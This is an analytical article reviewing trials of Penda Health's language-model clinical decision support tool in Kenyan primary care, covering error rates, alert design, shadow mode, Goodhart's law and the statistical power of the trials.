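Early feedback gave Penda little sign of danger. Clinicians rated 31 per cent of the answers, and 99.5 per cent of those ratings were thumbs up. Penda's own staff checked 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 they could assess. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) later reported that a panel of Kenyan physicians had examined 1,469 visits and judged 7.8 per cent of the answers to contain harmful recommendations. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so luck probably doesn't explain the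 difference. The panel may have applied a stricter standard. It also reviewed only the longest type of answer, which made up 15 per cent of requests.

Clinicians at least partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58 per cent). The advice reduced the danger in only 118 of the 547 visits (22 per cent) where the panel had found a safety concern in the clinician's original notes. These figures appear to show both over-reliance and under-reliance in the same clinics, although in most of the cases the panel considered serious, the advice had failed to correct a mistake already in the notes, so "following" it may have meant changing nothing. Agweyu and colleagues found no patients harmed as a result.

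### Warnings in the background

The second version of Penda's assistant, introduced in January 2025, checks every visit automatically. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or leave. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up alert before continuing but can still reject the advice.

Penda went round the design cycle several times before and after launch. The accounts by Korom and colleagues and in OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) include these changes:

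| Problem | How Penda found it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Advice arrived after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient | Testing before launch | The check runs when the clinician leaves a section of the notes, not when the patient leaves for the pharmacy or laboratory |
| Closing one red alert set off another about unfinished notes | Testing before launch | Closing an alert no longer starts a new check |
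| Red alerts appeared for minor gaps in a patient's history | Testing with clinicians | A more lenient threshold for history; missing vital signs still trigger a red alert |
| Clinicians waited in case a warning was on its way | Early testing | A green tick when there is nothing to report |
| Alerts asked for children's blood pressure, which Penda doesn't routinely take | Clinicians' comments after launch | Instructions that fit Penda's usual practice |
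| Advice came too slowly in busy clinics | Watching clinicians at every clinic after launch | Faster code, with an average reply in under three seconds |

Penda's tests before launch had missed the speed fault because it got worse as more clinicians used the system at once. A small group of testers would not have encountered it, however carefully Penda chose them.

The timing of alerts and the thresholds for triggering them probably mattered as much as the quality of the advice. Clinicians find it awkward to take back what they have just told a patient, so a correct warning that arrives two minutes late may change nothing. And if the system flags every sparse patient history, clinicians may start closing alerts without reading them.

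Much of what Korom and colleagues call co-design was consultation. Frontline clinicians tested the system, answered surveys and joined discussions, while Penda's quality and technology teams wrote the specifications and set the thresholds. Still, these clinicians used the system with their own patients every day, so they knew it much better than the outside specialists who advised OpenAI on ChatGPT's answers to people in distress knew ChatGPT.

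### Shadow mode and alerts left in red

Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, it ran the system in shadow mode, recording the alerts without showing them. This let Penda see how often clinicians made the same mistakes and corrected them without help. Without this comparison, a clinician who remembered the missing blood test on her own would look the same as one who responded to an alert.

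Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the notes was still red. Suppose a clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a cold and gets a red alert. If she removes the drug, the system checks again and will probably return green or yellow, but if she closes the alert and carries on, the visit counts as left in red.

In the first month, the "left in red" rate was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups. Clinicians who had access to the alerts were seeing them only some of the time, or ignoring them. Penda reviewed the alerts, found most of them sound, and began coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic gave advice every week, and managers showed each clinician their own rate and how it ranked against their peers'. Penda also asked clinicians to type their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the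 patient had already collected the medicine. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40 per cent among the others.

The clinicians also seemed to learn. The share of visits in which the first check came out red fell from 45 to 35 per cent in the group with the tool, but not in the other group. The worst-performing tenth got worse towards the end, so coaching did not help everybody.

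Clinicians knew that managers were watching this measure, which made it vulnerable to Goodhart's law. The system has access only to the notes, so a clinician can sometimes clear an alert by writing more instead of treating the patient differently. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long in the group with the tool and 490 in the other. Still, the colours had some connection with quality. Physicians who reviewed the notes found diagnostic errors in 46 per cent of visits left in red for diagnosis, 35 per cent of those left in yellow and 21 per cent of those left in green. The colours for the choice of tests showed no such relationship.

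In shadow mode, clinicians can't see a warning that might save a patient. In the group without visible alerts, a young adult with chest pain died after the system had raised several hidden red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the group with visible alerts, an infant with low oxygen died early in the rollout, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the advice. A team that uses shadow mode should therefore decide beforehand how to handle hidden warnings that a patient's life is in danger. It could send them to a senior clinician immediately, although this would make the comparison group less like ordinary care.

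### Fewer errors in 2025

The first study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool or that the study concerned AI.

This table covers the main period, which began on 1 March. The first two columns are calculated from two sets of figures that Korom and colleagues report: the relative reductions and the numbers of visits needed to avoid one error.

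| Type of error | Visits with an error, no tool | Visits with an error, tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

A 13 per cent reduction in treatment errors would be worth having in a network with 400,000 visits a year, but the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool.

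Pairs of physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Random disagreement like this is more likely to hide a real difference between the groups than to create a false one, as long as the raters don't know which group they are judging.

The larger worry is that the raters were judging notes rather than the care itself. A clinician who examines a child's throat but doesn't write it down looks careless, and a tool that prompts her to write it down improves her score without improving the examination. When language models graded the same notes, the benefit was even larger, with 22 per cent fewer treatment errors by GPT-4.1's grading. Korom and colleagues suggest that this too may be Goodhart's law, because a language model had prompted the clinicians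 to write the kind of notes that language models grade highly.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Nigeria, gives good reason to take this worry seriously. Health workers at two clinics drafted a care plan for each patient, then could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics examined the same patients and compared the plans without knowing which were written before the feedback and which after. According to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the assisted plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests did not show that the feedback helped health workers detect significantly more disease.

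The Nigerian clinics used a different system, and their result does not prove that only record-keeping improved in Kenya. Some of the reductions in Kenya were in errors that a good note can't easily hide, such as prescribing the wrong medicine. Still, reviewers who see only the notes cannot confidently distinguish better care from better record-keeping.

OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the Kenyan study and advised Penda on developing the tool. It also took part in the analysis and writing, and chose the physicians who rated the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI. Random assignment and blinded rating limit a sponsor's influence on the result, but OpenAI still had an interest in which findings got the most attention.

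Patients' own reports were inconclusive. Eight days after a visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group (p = 0.23). Only about 39 per cent of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Among patients who had received an inappropriate medicine, 7.9 per cent did so, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients may have thought a visit was better if it ended with a prescription, much as chatbot users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

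### The 2026 trial

The second study began four days after the first ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a trial published in Nature Medicine, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool's alerts. The officers saw 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

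Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two physicians from a panel of six judged each reported case. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which clinicians had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The tool could have prevented as many as 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one extra. A large benefit or a large harm is therefore unlikely, but a small benefit remains possible.

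The notes improved again. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. If 80 per cent of diagnoses were appropriate without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.74 would raise the figure to 87 per cent, making an appropriate diagnosis 9 per cent more likely. The epocrates summary for doctors, *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026), misreads the odds when it describes clinicians with the tool as about 70 per cent more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis.

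Two features of the trial could have hidden part of any benefit. During the trial, Penda added no incentives for using the tool, whereas in 2025 it had coached clinicians heavily. The comparison group may also have learned from the tool, since Penda had offered the first version across its clinics in 2024 and the two groups worked side by side.

The outcome measure could also miss harm, and it gave a lingering cough the same weight as a death. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home and his cold had cleared up, a phone call two weeks later might well have recorded a success.

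### When raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw figures suggest that the tool made things slightly worse, and the adjusted figure suggests that it made them better. This can happen when the groups contain different mixtures of patients. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

| | Treatment failures without the tool | Treatment failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
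| Clinic B | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 68 of 3,000 (2.3%) |

The tool reduces failures in both clinics, by a quarter in A and a fifth in B. But two-thirds of the patients with the tool attended clinic A, where treatment fails more often with or without the tool, so the combined failure rate rises. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion.

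Something similar probably happened in Kenya. The researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, so the busiest clinicians in a clinic could all end up in one group. The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23 per cent of the patients whose clinicians had the tool but 9 per cent of those whose clinicians did not. For the Pipeline clinic, the shares were 2 and 13 per cent. The 2025 study had randomised clinicians separately within each clinic, which is a simple way to limit such imbalances.

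The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model and is still uncertain. NPR reported a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The interval runs from a 45 per cent decrease in the odds to an 8 per cent increase. Agweyu and colleagues also estimated that the tool did better in 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent pieces of evidence because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

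### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose treatment fails for a share *p*1 of patients without a tool and *p*2 with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*1(1 − *p*1) + *p*2(1 − *p*2)] / (*p*1 − *p*2)²

For a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, the part in square brackets is 0.0344 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so *n* is about 10,800.

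This assumes that every patient provides independent evidence. But patients who share a clinician also share that clinician's habits, so 90 patients of one clinician tell researchers less than 90 patients of 90 clinicians. The number of patients has to be multiplied by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ measures how similar the results of one clinician's patients are. It ranges from 0, when they are no more alike than the results of different clinicians' patients, to 1, when they are identical. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies that ρ is about 0.0056.

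| Change to detect | Patients per group, if independent | Patients per group, with a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,200 | 69,300 |
| Hospital admission or death, 0.4% to 0.3% | 54,700 | 82,100 |

The researchers had designed the trial to detect the first of these changes, a halving of treatment failures. This was optimistic, since treatment errors fell by 13 per cent in the 2025 study. If every treatment failure resulted from such an error, and the tool prevented dangerous errors as often as others, failures would also fall by 13 per cent, from 2.0 to about 1.75 per cent. The effect could be smaller, because some patients fail to recover despite perfect treatment. It could also be larger if the tool mainly prevents the most dangerous errors.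 There is some support for this, as treatment errors fell by 18 per cent in visits with a red alert about treatment.

The total in the third row is about 139,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, gave NPR the same figure for a trial that could detect a meaningful difference, although his assumptions may have differed. Recruiting that many patients at the trial's rate would take more than three years.

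Adding patients isn't always enough, either, because the design effect grows with *m*. A group of *k* clinicians can never provide more evidence than *k*/ρ independent patients would. For the 52 clinicians who had the tool, that limit is about 9,300, which is less than the 10,800 needed to detect a fall to 1.5 per cent. With the same clinicians, the trial would have fallen short however long it ran. With 90 patients per clinician, it would need about 180 clinicians per group, far more than Penda employs.

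Errors are much easier to study because they are common. A study needs only about 750 visits per group to detect the fall in treatment errors seen in 2025, before adjusting for visits that share a clinician. This is a good reason to use process measures while improving a product. It also explains why far more of the evidence about AI in medicine concerns errors than patient outcomes.

A benefit is particularly hard to find in primary care. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients have conditions that get better by themselves. A trial restricted to patients at higher risk, such as newborns with a fever, would need fewer people because treatment would fail more often, but its result might not apply to other patients.

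### What the trial found about safety

The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. In the group with the tool, 14 patients were admitted or died, compared with 17 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Agweyu and colleagues saw no serious harm from the tool among 4,693 patients. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600, or as many as 250 people across Penda's 400,000 visits a year. The true number may well be zero, but they warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms.

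The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 91.8 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2 per cent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5 per cent of the alerts, partly followed 57.3 per cent and rejected the rest. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases. As most of the alerts were sound, ignoring good advice was probably a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. That would be a reason to improve the coaching, though clinicians who learn to follow every red alert will also follow the 4 per cent that are unsafe or inappropriate.

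The tool may also have had smaller effects on time and spending. In 2025, the typical consultation lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without. At that difference, a clinician who sees 30 patients a day would need an extra hour and 42 minutes, and patients would wait longer. In the 2026 trial, however, the typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The model cost about 4 US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient. These figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the tool and coaching its users.

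### The comparison that nobody made

Both studies compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who didn't. Neither tested a version built without user involvement, such as one with the original thresholds and no green tick. Any benefit could therefore have come from the language model alone, and the studies can't show how much Penda's months of testing added.

Treatment errors fell by 4.3 per cent in the first month of the 2025 study and by 12.7 per cent in the main period, after Penda made its repairs and started coaching. The difference between those figures is uncertain, because chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time, according to a rough calculation from their confidence intervals. Even if the improvement was real, clinicians had also had a month's practice, so nobody can tell how much of it came from faster software, better thresholds, coaching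 or experience.

Penda could have separated some of these with little extra effort by starting coaching at a random half of its clinics and waiting a month at the others. If coaching cut the left in red rate from 40 to 20 per cent, about 80 visits per group would be enough to detect the drop if visits were independent. But clinicians differ considerably in how they respond to alerts, so ρ would be much higher than for treatment failure. With a ρ of 0.1 and 90 visits per clinician, the design effect would be 9.9, and the test would need about 780 visits, or roughly nine clinicians, per group. Randomising whole clinics would take somewhat more. The same design could test the yellow bell or the timing of the alerts. It would show whether a change affects clinicians' behaviour, but finding out whether it affects patients would still take tens of thousands of patients.

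A trial in Pakistan similarly leaves open how much it helps to train physicians to use AI. Physicians who used GPT-4o scored 71 per cent on a test of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43 per cent for those who used ordinary online resources, according to LUMS, a university in Lahore. Both groups had first received 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes, so the study, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, measured only the model's benefit to trained physicians.

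*Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* (Trinkley, 2021) comes closest to the missing comparison, though it involves no language model. It compared two alerts that remind clinicians to prescribe a beta-blocker, a drug that helps people with a common form of heart failure live longer. A software vendor had supplied one alert. Researchers had designed the other with clinicians and patients and tested it with clinicians. The researchers randomly assigned each of 28 US primary care clinics to one of the two alerts.

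The alert designed with users led to a new prescription 14 per cent of the time, and the vendor's alert never did. This is good evidence that design can change what clinicians do, but the trial was small. The two alerts appeared only 106 and 59 times, and the researchers stopped the trial early because the vendor's alert was having no effect. They also randomised whole clinics but analysed each alert as if it were independent, which makes the result look more certain than it was.

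Trinkley also reports that clinicians "adopted" 62 per cent of the user-designed alerts and 29 per cent of the vendor's. That comparison is less convincing, because doing anything except dismissing an alert outright counted as adopting it, and only the vendor's alert had a dismiss button. The easiest way to close the user-designed alert was to accept it, which prepared an order for the drug. Two clinicians accidentally ordered a beta-blocker this way. The pharmacy processed both prescriptions, but neither patient collected the medicine. The health system later extended the user-designed alert to all its sites, according to *Sustained Effect of Clinical Decision Support for Heart Failure* (2023).
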